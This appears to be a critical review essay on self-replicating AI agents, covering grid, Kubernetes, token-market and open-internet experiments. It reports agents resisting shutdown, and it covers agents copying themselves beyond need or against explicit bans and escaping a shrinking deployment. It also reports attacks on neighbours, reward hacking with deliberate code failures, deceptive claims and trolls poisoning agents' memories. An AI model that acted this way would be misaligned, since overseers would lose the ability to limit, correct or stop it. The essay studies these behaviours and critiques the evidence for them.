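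The version that encouraged honesty is also difficult to interpret. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every bid after this guidance, but it is hard to credit honesty for the wins because the model still made false claims in about 40% of its turns. It made about five false claims per session, more than it did without the guidance. Ying and colleagues treat this total as a sign of rhetorical effort, although they define it as the number of deceptive claims.

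Ying and colleagues show that reflection can produce, in a single session, instructions that help agents win several times as often. They don't show selection spreading such instructions, though it could if agents passed them to their copies.

### Does survival as the only reward prevent gaming?

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Survival is the Only Reward* that reward hacking becomes unstable when agents face real consequences instead of a score, because a strategy that exploits the reward without helping the agent persist uses up what it needs to continue. If they are right, the useless survivors in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market seem hard to explain.

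The environment in their experiment, however, rewards freeing storage space. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, writes and runs code in a simulated computer network. If a run frees more space for the agent than it uses, the system keeps the run as training data. After about 4,500 examples, the system trains a new version of the model, which replaces the old one. The system prompt also gives the model the goal of finding and freeing space for future backups.

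Survival in this experiment did not depend on storage, although storage could help a real agent survive by giving it room for copies. Dodgson and colleagues followed three lineages for 13 versions each, and none could die. One lineage got steadily worse after version 11 and ended close to where it had started, but it stayed in the experiment. When an agent made its simulated network unusable, the system gave it a new one, whereas a real agent that destroyed its own host might not get another chance.

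Selection determined which runs entered the training data, and it seems to have worked. In the most successful lineage, the share of available space that the model freed rose from about 3% to 17% in separate test runs. No control model was trained on randomly chosen runs, so some of the increase could come from additional training on the environment. The increase is not in itself evidence against reward hacking, because the system measured freed space.

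In the same lineage, a behaviour that the system did not measure got worse. The share of code that worked on the first attempt rose from 11% to 55% during the early training rounds, then fell to zero by version 6 and stayed there. Over the whole experiment, the share of code that ran at all rose from 21% to 85%. The model could still write correct code. It solved 76% of problems on a standard programming test at the first attempt, compared with 78% for the original model.

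Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the model got up to three chances to fix an error. Dodgson and colleagues think it learned to fail on purpose because error messages gave it useful information. A simpler explanation may be that every step of a successful run received the same credit, including failed attempts that the model later corrected, and a run with corrections produced more training examples than a flawless one. Failing first could therefore have spread through the training data even if the error messages were useless.

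Their result is compatible with Pilgrim and colleagues'. In both experiments, the rewarded quantity improved while a behaviour that carried no reward or penalty got worse. If survival is the only criterion, an agent cannot game it, because whatever helps it survive counts as success. But an operator usually wants something besides survival, such as the right answer.

*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the same problem in the video game Pong, with simpler agents that were not language models. When the agents only had to survive, they exploited the environment instead of playing the way the researchers wanted. The researchers then required them to score regularly to stay alive, and the agents found a position where they could score by bouncing the ball off the side of the paddle instead of the front.

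## Do agents put survival ahead of the task even without selection?

After training, a language model may already tend to keep itself running. The first generation of agents would then have this tendency without any evolution.

An early start like this makes selection faster and more reliable. If 100 of the 1,000 agents in the worker and copier example had started as copiers, copiers would have reached half the population in about 8 steps instead of 24, and they would almost never have died out by chance. But selection can only amplify a tendency that differs between agents and that their copies inherit.

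### Eight models on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents into a version of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move one cell, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce an offspring. It gained 50 units by finding an energy source. Agents could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill it and take its energy.

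The prompt explained these rules but set no goal. It did tell agents that they would "die" if their energy fell below zero and that they could "attack and kill" others. At every step, agents received a status report listing their parent, their descendants and the number of steps they had survived.

When energy was plentiful, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps, which Masumori and Ikegami interpret as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. They used only GPT-4o-mini for this test because a growing population was expensive to run. The growth is weak evidence for a drive, because reproducing is one of six actions in the published prompt, and an agent that picked at random would choose it one time in six. Most such agents would reproduce soon after they had enough energy and a few much later, which is roughly the pattern they found. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements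 with a random walk, but they did not compare how often agents reproduced with what random choice would produce.

In a test of behaviour under extreme scarcity, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour would give it at most 20 more. In a separate test, agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route either was safe or crossed a poison zone, and the prompt warned that stepping on poison would soon kill them.

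| Model | Trials with an attack | Attacks when told it is a game | Compliance, safe route | Compliance, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
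| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so each model probably had six trials in each condition. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials.

Only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80%, though Masumori and Ikegami attribute such rates to "the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they also count among the larger models, never attacked, so their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive doesn't follow from their results. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials, which shortened its own life.

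GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% with the added sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." Masumori and Ikegami take this as a hint that the original attacks reflected a genuine instinct rather than game-playing. An agent that wanted to survive might care less about dying in a game, but the result fits equally well with a model that responds to the kind of story it seems to be in. With six trials per condition, the drop could also be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.08).

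The fall in compliance from 100% to 33% is more convincing because three models showed it, but it is less clear that these models put survival ahead of the task. The three other models, which always complied on the poisoned route, got only about half as far north as on the safe one, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that dies halfway doesn't complete the task either, and many operators would prefer one that turns back.

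The models date from October 2024 to May 2025, and by October 2026 their developers had all released newer ones. The results show what some models did in 2025 but are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Copying to handle a load

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, used a setting closer to ordinary work. Each agent ran as an online service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops copies of programs on request. Incoming requests increased until the service became too slow, and the agent had to bring its response time and queue back to a healthy level. Its instructions did not mention copying, but it could run a standard command to start more instances of its own service.

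Three instances were enough. Zhang and colleagues measured how often an agent made more copies than it needed:

overuse rate = trials in which n > n_required / all trials

Here n is the number of copies in a trial. The experiment included ten trials for each of 21 models, but some models are counted twice because they were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves and restored the service in every trial. Claude added exactly two instances each time, so its overuse rate was 0%. Qwen added 6.6 instances on average, and its overuse rate was 100%. The two models would have scored the same on a test that recorded only whether an agent could copy itself.

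Fourteen of the 21 models made too many copies at least once, and seven did so in at least half their trials. A model that rarely exceeds the limit can still exceed it by a lot. GPT-4o went over in only one of ten trials but made 38 copies in total, so that trial produced at least 11 even if the other nine produced three each.

Extra copies need not indicate a wish to survive. The agents' instructions asked for a healthy service and did not penalize extra instances, so adding too many was safer than adding too few. New instances also take time to start. In one trial, Qwen3-8B went from one instance to two and saw no improvement. With step-by-step reasoning on, it considered that the new instance might not be ready yet, and waited. Without reasoning, it tended to add more immediately. The overuse rate was 50% with reasoning and 70% without, but the difference is only two trials.

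In Qu and colleagues' terms, most of this copying is also closer to scaling than to reproduction, because the new instances only shared the work of one service.

Zhang and colleagues then told four of the models not to consume any cluster resources, so that copying would violate an instruction. In another version, they added that an agent that failed its task would be shut down and replaced.

| Model | Trials with copying, original task | With the ban | With the ban and the shutdown threat |
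|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues see a "concerning tendency" to ignore limits when self-preservation is at stake. Yet the threat changed the rate of copying for only one model, o4-mini, and only by one trial in ten. That model's total number of copies also rose from two to ten, but a couple of unusual trials could account for this. The threat applied only if the agent failed, so it gave the agent another reason to complete the task. An agent with no interest in surviving might have responded the same way.

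Their results show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying entirely under the ban, but Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying in every trial. This contradicts their statement that the Claude models stopped entirely.

### A service that keeps shrinking

A second scenario threatened the agent's service directly. An automated process kept removing instances to free up resources, and any copies the agent added to the same deployment (the group of instances that the cluster manages together) could be removed too. The agent could escape this only by setting up a separate deployment with at least three instances.

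*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents this scenario as new in version 1.5, published in February. Its figures for the scenario are the same as Zhang and colleagues', and both groups work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the two publications count as one experiment. Liu and colleagues tested newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for other risks, but their replication results cover only the older set.

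| Model | Made too many copies under load | Copied itself under threat | Made too many copies under threat | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

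Of Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4, the model that showed more restraint in one situation showed less in the other. A model's restraint in one situation was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

Copy totals are harder to compare. Under threat, Qwen-2.5-72B copied itself in eight of ten trials but has a total of zero, so that total must exclude copies within the permitted number. In the load scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 has a total of 20 without ever exceeding the requirement, so that total must include such copies.

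The agents' instructions said that their "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available, and the experimenters counted an escape as completing the task, so it would be wrong to say that the agents put survival ahead of the task. The instructions also said that the cluster was short of resources, so the agents had to weigh the cluster's needs against an explicit order. Many followed the order, sometimes doing great harm to the cluster. This is a safety problem, but a program with no interest in its own survival could cause it too.

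### Agents that live on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) moved from simulations to the open internet. It ran six agents for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, on newer models than the earlier tests, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each call to a model used part of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The agents had no assigned task apart from continuing to exist.

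The agents were built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose standard prompt includes the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this instruction and described the agents as artificial life instead. Activity that the agents started without a message from anyone then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they made several changes during the run and cannot separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of the new description.

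Some of the behaviour looks like self-preservation. An agent called sami spent most of its early budget on being woken every five minutes. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it rewrote its identity file as a message to "the next self who wakes up". The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" procedure that would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere, but only after the group agreed that the agent's host machine had failed.

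The agents were much less successful at supporting themselves. None earned enough to keep going before its starting budget of $600 ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first independent income came on day 85, when a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that solves assigned problems well is markedly worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to survive.

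The agents failed partly because websites often require a phone number or a test that the user is human. But an overriding drive to survive should have appeared in more than essays and music. Masumori and colleagues report no harmful escalation, seizure of resources or attempt to escape containment. However, human supervisors could stop the agents at any time, and six agents are too few to rule out rare behaviour.

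The project also involved hardly any selection. The researchers paid to keep the agents running, so those that earned nothing stayed in the population.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that agents have a general drive to survive. The study simulated five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents died if their energy ran out or if the others voted to remove them. All ten agents survived in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash towns, three survived in a town with mixed models, and none survived with Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but, according to Gizmodo, failed to do what was necessary to survive and died within a week.

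Agents evidently did not need to commit crimes to survive. Fortune (2026) reports that the Claude agents committed none, while the Grok agents committed 183 and died out within four days. These figures come from Emergence AI, which built and promotes the platform. Its paper gives detailed results for only one run of each town, though the company says the other runs had similar outcomes.

### Four explanations

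The first explanation is that models learn survival behaviour from human text. Masumori and Ikegami favour it because people constantly write about avoiding danger and competing for resources. It explains why agents can talk and act like threatened people without being asked, but not why attack rates ranged from 0% to 83% among models that presumably learned from similar text. Later training, in which developers teach a model how to behave, probably accounts for some of the variation.

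Prompts that mention death or energy may also trigger the behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami tried softer wordings of "attack and kill" and found similar results, but don't report a version without the warning that agents would die. If wording matters as much as the "game" sentence suggests, a population whose prompts vary could become more self-preserving by keeping the prompts that trigger this behaviour.

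Sensible load management is the best explanation for most of the copying on the cluster. The agents had a service to protect, could make copies for free, and had incomplete information about whether the last copy had helped. Load management cannot explain the attacks on the grid, where there was no service to maintain.

The last possibility is a stable preference for survival, which should make a model behave consistently in different situations. The same version of Claude Sonnet 4 behaved inconsistently, walking into the poison in every trial but making too many copies in 90% of trials when its service was shrinking. A strong tendency to follow instructions could explain both results, whereas a wish to survive could explain only the copying. GPT-4o is a better candidate because it attacked its neighbour, avoided the poison, and made too many copies more often under threat than under load.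 However, a single added sentence may have stopped most of its attacks.

These explanations can overlap, because a model could acquire a stable preference from human text. To separate them, an experimenter could keep the model, tools and costs the same and change three things independently:

- **Wording:** the prompt says either that the agent will die or that the program will stop.
- **Cost to the task:** the work either fails without the agent or passes to a replacement that is certain to finish it equally well.
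- **Ownership:** the service under threat is either the agent's own or an unrelated one that the agent looks after.

If the behaviour depends only on the wording, the neutral version should remove most of it. An agent that is only managing a service should protect an unrelated service as carefully as its own, and should accept shutdown when a replacement is ready. An agent that prefers its own survival should resist shutdown even when a replacement is ready, on both the grid and the cluster. The replacement condition is the most informative because the agent no longer needs to keep running for the task to get done. Finding the source of such a preference would also require comparing versions of the same model before and after its later training.

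The experiment would also need many more trials than the ten that Zhang and colleagues ran in each condition. An experimenter would need about 290 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in copying from 20% to 30%, the size of the change in o4-mini.

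## What happened when AI agents had to earn and breed on the open internet?

The OpenLife agents received an allowance, but agents in Spore.fun had to raise money from strangers on the internet and pay for their own computing. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power for cryptocurrency, launched the project on 25 December 2024. They wanted the market to remove agents that earned nothing. An agent could breed if it raised enough money and would shut down otherwise.

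Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected the founding agent's posts on X, traced tokens and payments on the blockchain (the public ledger that records them), and held two one-hour interviews with core developers. The August 2025 version of their study describes the population as it stood on 18 May.

### How the agents earned and bred

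The agents raised money through meme coins, cryptocurrency tokens traded mainly because they are attracting attention. At birth, an agent issued its own token on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens, and opened an X account. It then posted memes and price announcements and replied to other users to build an audience. It spent its funds on its language model and on space in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect.

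An agent could breed once its token's fully diluted valuation reached $500,000. This is the token's current price multiplied by the total number of tokens, so it can be much larger than the amount in the agent's wallet. In May 2025, the founder had a token valuation of $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet. An agent that missed the threshold within a set period, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself.

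All the agents used the same language model, but each child received a copy of its parent's settings with random changes to traits such as posting frequency or prompt style. In principle, Spore.fun therefore met Lewontin's three conditions for selection.

### Thirteen offspring and one survivor

| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the founder) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (Adam and Eve) | 2 | 3 |
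| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Spore.fun's agents stopped averaging more than one offspring each in the third generation, so the population could no longer grow. By 18 May 2025, only the founder was still alive. Hu and Rong blame external pressures and mention a "meme-coin winter", a slump that would have hurt every agent regardless of its settings.

After five generations, only the founding agent remained, and all its mutated descendants were gone. Its survival doesn't show that its settings were better, because it had had the longest time to attract followers, and a random choice of one survivor from the fourteen agents would have picked it one time in fourteen.

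Some settings may have worked better than others before the lineages died out, but the study cannot show this. Hu and Rong collected posts only from the founder, and they don't report which settings changed in which child. Even with that information, thirteen offspring would be too few to tell whether a child did better because of a useful mutation or a lucky launch date.

Two later papers discuss the project but don't update the count. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues called systems of this kind economically and adaptively limited because most depend on a single source of income, typically meme coins. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, August 2026) describes the agents as if they were still running.

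### Where the surprises came from

Hu and Rong describe five patterns that neither the code nor its authors had anticipated. None of them requires selection among agents.

| Pattern | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Sudden demand for new tokens | Environment: human traders |
| Predatory trading bots and the defences against them | Environment, followed by changes from developers |
| Insults in an agent's memory | Environment, acting through the model during a run |
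| Disagreement between Adam and Eve | The model during a run, followed by changes from developers |
| Platform limits | Environment: X's rules |

One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they launched. The two agents had barely done anything by then, so these early valuations can't have reflected much inherited behaviour. In the breeder's equation, a boom can create a large selection differential but little response, because offspring do not inherit their parent's launch date. Hu and Rong conclude that public attention can matter more to an agent's early prospects than the coded rules.

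The bots, known as snipers, watched the wallets that paid for launches, since anyone can inspect a wallet on a public blockchain. When a parent launched a child's token, the snipers bought the initial supply in the same block, or batch of transactions. This shut out ordinary buyers and left the child short of funds. Hu and Rong report that snipers wiped out "Generation 1" this way. The founder was still alive in May, so "Generation 1" can't mean the founder and probably refers to an early round of launches.

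The developers responded by hastily writing a patch that spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers complained that this was effectively a swindle announced in advance. In the next version, an agent created candidate launches one at a time, abandoned any with suspicious early trading, and published a token's address only when the buyers looked genuine.

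Hu and Rong call this a co-evolutionary arms race and compare it to Tierra. But resistance in Tierra came from mutation and selection, whereas in Spore.fun, people saw launches fail and rewrote the code. The later patches do choose among several trial launches, but not among agents with different inherited settings.

Internet trolls poisoned the agents' memories. The agents stored every mention and reply they received and drew on them when writing new posts, a feature the developers had built to make the agents' behaviour more varied. By repeating an insult often enough, trolls could get an agent to repeat it too. The insult did nothing to help the agent survive. In describing how agents breed, Hu and Rong say that a child receives its parent's settings but do not mention the parent's memory.

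### Adam and Eve

The split between Adam and Eve looks the most like evolution. A developer proposed letting the community contribute "DNA" to Adam and Eve's offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its children's bloodline, but Eve welcomed the idea. The two had identical settings, so mutation cannot explain the difference. Hu and Rong attribute it to the different experiences in their memories.

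This is plausible, but the evidence is a single disagreement between one pair of agents. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same memory can also give opposite answers. Either answer could also have come from the model's training data, which includes stories about machines that reject their makers and machines that cooperate with them. To test the role of memory, a researcher could ask each agent the same question many times, then swap their memories and ask again.

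Hu and Rong also write that two weeks of separate experience turned the clones into founders of different political economies. The split seems to have happened sooner. Post IDs on X encode the time of posting, and the ID of Tong's memo describing the split corresponds to 31 December 2024, six days after the project launched.

The disagreement became a difference between lineages through the memo, not through the agents' memories. Adam's descendants would launch on Pump.fun without protection against snipers, a strategy that accepted many deaths for a chance at a few spectacular successes. Eve's would accept proposals from people, limit how much any one person could contribute and reserve fixed shares of their money for trading, running costs and a payment to the parent. Selection could have acted on these rules, and comparing the lineages would have been informative. But both had died out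 by May, and Hu and Rong don't report how each fared.

### Did the agents exploit rate limits?

Hu and Rong discuss X's rate limits as a constraint on Spore.fun's agents, and the project offers no evidence that agents learn to exploit such limits. X allows each account 2,400 posts a day, with further caps on each half-hour, and forbids repetitive posting and attempts to manipulate trends. Accounts that use X's developer interface need a verified phone number. Since April 2025, X has also had a policy against inauthentic accounts that lets it suspend or slow down bots it considers manipulative.

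Hu and Rong take these details from X's published rules. They report no agent reaching the cap or finding a way around it. The founder doesn't seem to have come close. Hu and Rong give its total as 17,232 posts, although the 946 original posts and 16,268 replies they list add up to 17,214. Over the 120 days from January to April, either total averages about 143 posts a day, or one every ten minutes. That is 6% of the daily cap, which an account could reach only by posting every 36 seconds around the clock.

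The founder may still have hit the half-hourly caps at times, because an average doesn't show bursts. Hu and Rong give no breakdown that would show whether it did.

Breeding increased a lineage's total allowance, because every child opened an account with its own allowance of 2,400 posts. In the hypothetical case of a cap per account, variants that opened more accounts could spread for this reason. But Spore.fun's developers had written account opening into every agent's life cycle, and a founder that used 6% of its allowance had little need for another.

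Hu, the first author of both papers, describes the case more boldly in the later one, *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about a fictional technical standard from 2035. In its background section, Hu and Fangting write that the earlier study documents "opportunistic exploitation of platform mechanics". In the earlier study, however, the agents were mostly the victims of exploitation. Snipers exploited their public wallets, and trolls exploited their memory. The agents came closest to exploiting the platform when they launched several tokens and abandoned those that snipers had bought, but developers had written that strategy for them.

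There seems to be no well-documented case elsewhere of deployed agents evolving to exploit a rate limit.

### Automaton's built-in frugality

An agent that cuts its spending as its money runs out can look like an animal saving energy in a famine. In Automaton, an open-source agent that the engineer Sigil Wen released in early 2026, this behaviour is in the code from the start. The documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton* describes four tiers, which depend on how much credit the agent has left:

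| Tier | Prescribed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the most capable models and runs frequent background checks |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

The first automaton could do all this on its first day, before it had any descendants, so its frugality and its death are both designed. Selection might later change how frugal the agents are, but it is not needed to explain why they economise.

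Automaton leaves room for evolution. A successful agent rents a new server, puts money in its child's wallet and writes the child's opening instructions, which can differ from those the parent received. Agents can also edit most of their own source code and keep a file describing who they are. The developers limit how often an agent can modify itself.

Every child receives three rules in a file that no agent can edit. The first forbids harm and takes priority over survival. The second allows an agent to survive only through honest work that others voluntarily pay for, and the third forbids deception. Selection cannot change the wording, but it could favour children whose opening instructions lead them to interpret the rules loosely. The critical tier might make this more likely, because an agent in that tier is "seeking any path to revenue" just when honest work has failed to bring in enough.

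### What did deployed automatons do?

Conway Research writes that selection pressure determines which lineages survive. Lineages can only form if automatons reproduce, and there is little reliable evidence that deployed ones did so or even earned enough to cover their costs.

Most of the available figures count installations. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said in an interview that thousands of automatons were "pinging GitHub", which hosts the code. The program checks GitHub for updates, so these contacts suggest that many copies were running, including any that people had started just to try the program. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts the number of registered agents at over 18,000 within days of the launch. A registration doesn't show whether the agent earned anything, how long it lasted, or whether a person or a parent agent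 started it.

The project's website announced that the first automaton was already earning money. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investor newsletter, repeats this without any financial records to support it. A large balance would not prove that an agent had earned money, because the software includes a command that lets the creator send it funds.

Qu and colleagues give a condition that an investigator could check. An agent funds itself if, over a given period,

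E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is its expected revenue. The costs are, in order, model use, external tools, servers, transaction fees and waste from failures and retries. To apply this to an automaton, the investigator would need its full payment history and would have to exclude gifts from its owner. Revenue alone can be misleading. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said on LinkedIn that his agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is at most about ten cents per post before production costs.

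About two months after Automaton's launch, Qu and colleagues still saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. The population also depended on a person for room to grow. Wen reports in the documentation that he has bought more servers so that there are "more homes for automatons".

Accounts that appear to come from agents themselves are weak evidence, because a language model can write movingly about mortality regardless of what the agent did. *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die*, a blog post whose narrator seems to be an AI system, describes an agent with 15.9 days of funds left that shows something like a craving to keep existing. It is unclear whether this agent was an automaton. The supposed craving consisted of targets such as keeping the balance above $5, and the narrator admits that it may have been only a programmed objective.

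### Breeding servers in a replica of the market

There are detailed records of births and deaths for a simpler system, EternalSeedBox, although it ran in a copy of the market rather than on the open internet. It is a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos and make decisions by fixed rules, without a language model. Every twelve hours, a server checks its finances and can extend its lease or start a child. If it has less than two days left, it sends its money to the richest live server it knows of.

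Each server inherits a level of caution, c. It can breed only if it would still have enough money afterwards to run for 60 × (1 + c) days. The first server's caution is 0.5, so it must keep enough money for 90 days. A child's caution is its parent's plus or minus a small random amount, and the code also moves it a fifth of the way back towards 0.5.

In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) ran the servers' actual code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and an online server market. Real servers would have cost €98 a month each, and a 510-day run would have had to happen in real time.

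In one run, the first server received €10,000 and the fleet had no other income. All 33 births happened in the first 25 days, and by day 153 every server was dead. A single server that never bred could have lived on the same money for over eight years. The fleet bought roughly the same total server time but used it up much sooner, so without income a lineage that bred less would have lasted longer.

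The other run added simulated income, which stopped whenever the fleet reached 60 servers and resumed when it had shrunk to 40. Over 510 days there were 268 births and 190 deaths. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected cautious servers to breed more slowly but survive the pauses better. To give caution time to diverge, they compared the two halves of the population only after day 200:

| Group | Births per day, with income | Deaths per server per day, without income |
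|---|---|---|
| Low caution | 0.0294 | 0.0066 |
| High caution | 0.0198 | 0.0088 |

Cautious servers did breed more slowly, but they also died faster in the pauses. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution.

However, the make-up of the fleet does not show this. On day 450, about 40% of live servers were in the low-caution group (below 0.432) and about 43% were in the high-caution group (above 0.504). Average caution had risen to about 0.56 by the eighth generation. Mutation pulls caution towards 0.5, which works against selection for low caution, since a parent at 0.40 has children that average 0.42. This bias can't explain a rise above 0.5, but drift could, because few servers belonged to the later generations. The result comes from a single run without a neutral control, so the difference in birth rates could also be partly luck.

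The developers can also change the whole fleet at once, because every server checks for new code once a minute and installs it. Dogariu and Pouwelse found this useful for adjusting thresholds during development. A sudden change in caution across the fleet could therefore result from a developer's edit.

The servers' work had no effect on which of them survived. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the simulated income at ten times the rent, partly because their replica of the Bitcoin network lost about half of all payments. They divided this income among the servers at random, so a server that shared no videos would have earned as much, on average, as one that shared thousands.

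## How can an emergent adaptation be told from a designed one?

If caution rises across the EternalSeedBox fleet, the cause could be selection, chance or a developer's edit, and a chart of average caution would look much the same in each case. To tell these causes apart, an investigator has to find out how the trait became common. Researchers have often asked instead whether anyone expected the trait, which is easier to answer.

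### Surprise as a test

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that their field called almost any unexpected result emergent. They proposed three conditions for using the word:

- **Design:** the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
- **Observation:** an observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system over time, in a different language L2.
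- **Surprise:** the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a cell, it switches the cell's colour and turns left or right depending on what the colour was. After thousands of moves it starts building a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. The highway isn't written into the rules, so the ant passes the test. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls ends up following walls, but it fails because anyone who knows both rules can predict this.

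Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules passed the surprise test in 1987. Ronald and colleagues suggest that they may no longer pass, because the technique has become common in computer graphics. The birds' behavior hasn't changed, so the result depends on what the observer knows. Ronald and colleagues accept this, and judge emergence by how hard it is to get over the surprise. Ronald and Sipper (2001) keep the same criterion. A researcher could also write down expectations before the experiment. This would prevent claims of surprise made in hindsight, but the test would still measure the researcher's foresight.

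For self-replicating agents, a more basic problem with the test is that surprise is not evidence of selection. Langton's ant passes the test, although it never copies itself and has no rivals. Selection can also produce results that someone predicted. An economist might have guessed that a charge per token would shorten the answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, but the short answers would still have spread by selection.

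### What a trait is for

The selected-effect account instead bases a trait's function on its history. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Wright meant his definition to cover tools as well, since a person installs a switch because of what it does. Ruth Millikan later tied function more closely to copying. On her account, a trait's function is whatever its earlier copies did that helps explain why more copies followed. A new invention has no earlier copies, so she derives its function from its maker's purposes.

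Requiring copying avoids a well-known objection to Wright. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the gas before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, yet releasing gas is hardly its function. The software equivalent is a bug that disables the error log and survives because nobody sees it. If only one agent has the bug and that agent never reproduces, the bug is not an adaptation, even though it has lasted.

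The account also settles the case of a trait that a designer foresaw but did not want. Suppose a developer tells agents to retry after an error so that a brief network failure doesn't end a job. She foresees that some agents will keep retrying after the job has become pointless, and she accepts this. The instruction's function is to get agents through network failures. The pointless retrying is a side effect, because she would have written the same instruction even if no agent would do this.

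Now suppose the copies vary in how long they retry, and those that keep running longest leave the most copies. Longer retrying then spreads because it keeps agents running, and this effect becomes its function. The developer foresaw this, but she neither wrote the longer retry setting nor kept it for that effect, so it is an emergent adaptation.

### Reading the record

The easiest test is to read the code, the prompts and the change log, which can show that somebody wrote the behaviour in. Automaton's documentation prescribes its frugality, so that behaviour needs no further investigation. The log can also show whether developers changed the agent later. It should include the version of any hosted model, since the company that runs the model can change it without anyone editing the agent.

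Even if the record is empty, the model's training or reasoning could have caused the behaviour. To check for this, an investigator can start a new agent with the founder's prompt and an empty memory, then put it in the same situation. If the new agent shows the behaviour on its first day, the behaviour can arise without being inherited from earlier agents.

### Comparing with a neutral control

A neutral control tests for drift and mutation bias. Pilgrim and colleagues ran theirs as a live experiment, but a control can also be a matter of bookkeeping. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, gave every genotype, or distinct set of inherited instructions, a counter that rises by one for each time step in which the genotype exists. If a_i(t) is the counter of genotype i at time t, and D(t) is the number of genotypes then present, the mean activity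 is

Ā(t) = Σ a_i(t) / D(t)

Useful genotypes tend to last, so high activity may indicate adaptation. But a genotype can also last because nothing happens to replace it. Bedau and colleagues therefore paired each run with a "neutral shadow". The shadow copies the real run's mutation rate and the timing of every birth and death, but selects at random which creature reproduces or dies. They then subtracted the shadow's activity from the real activity.

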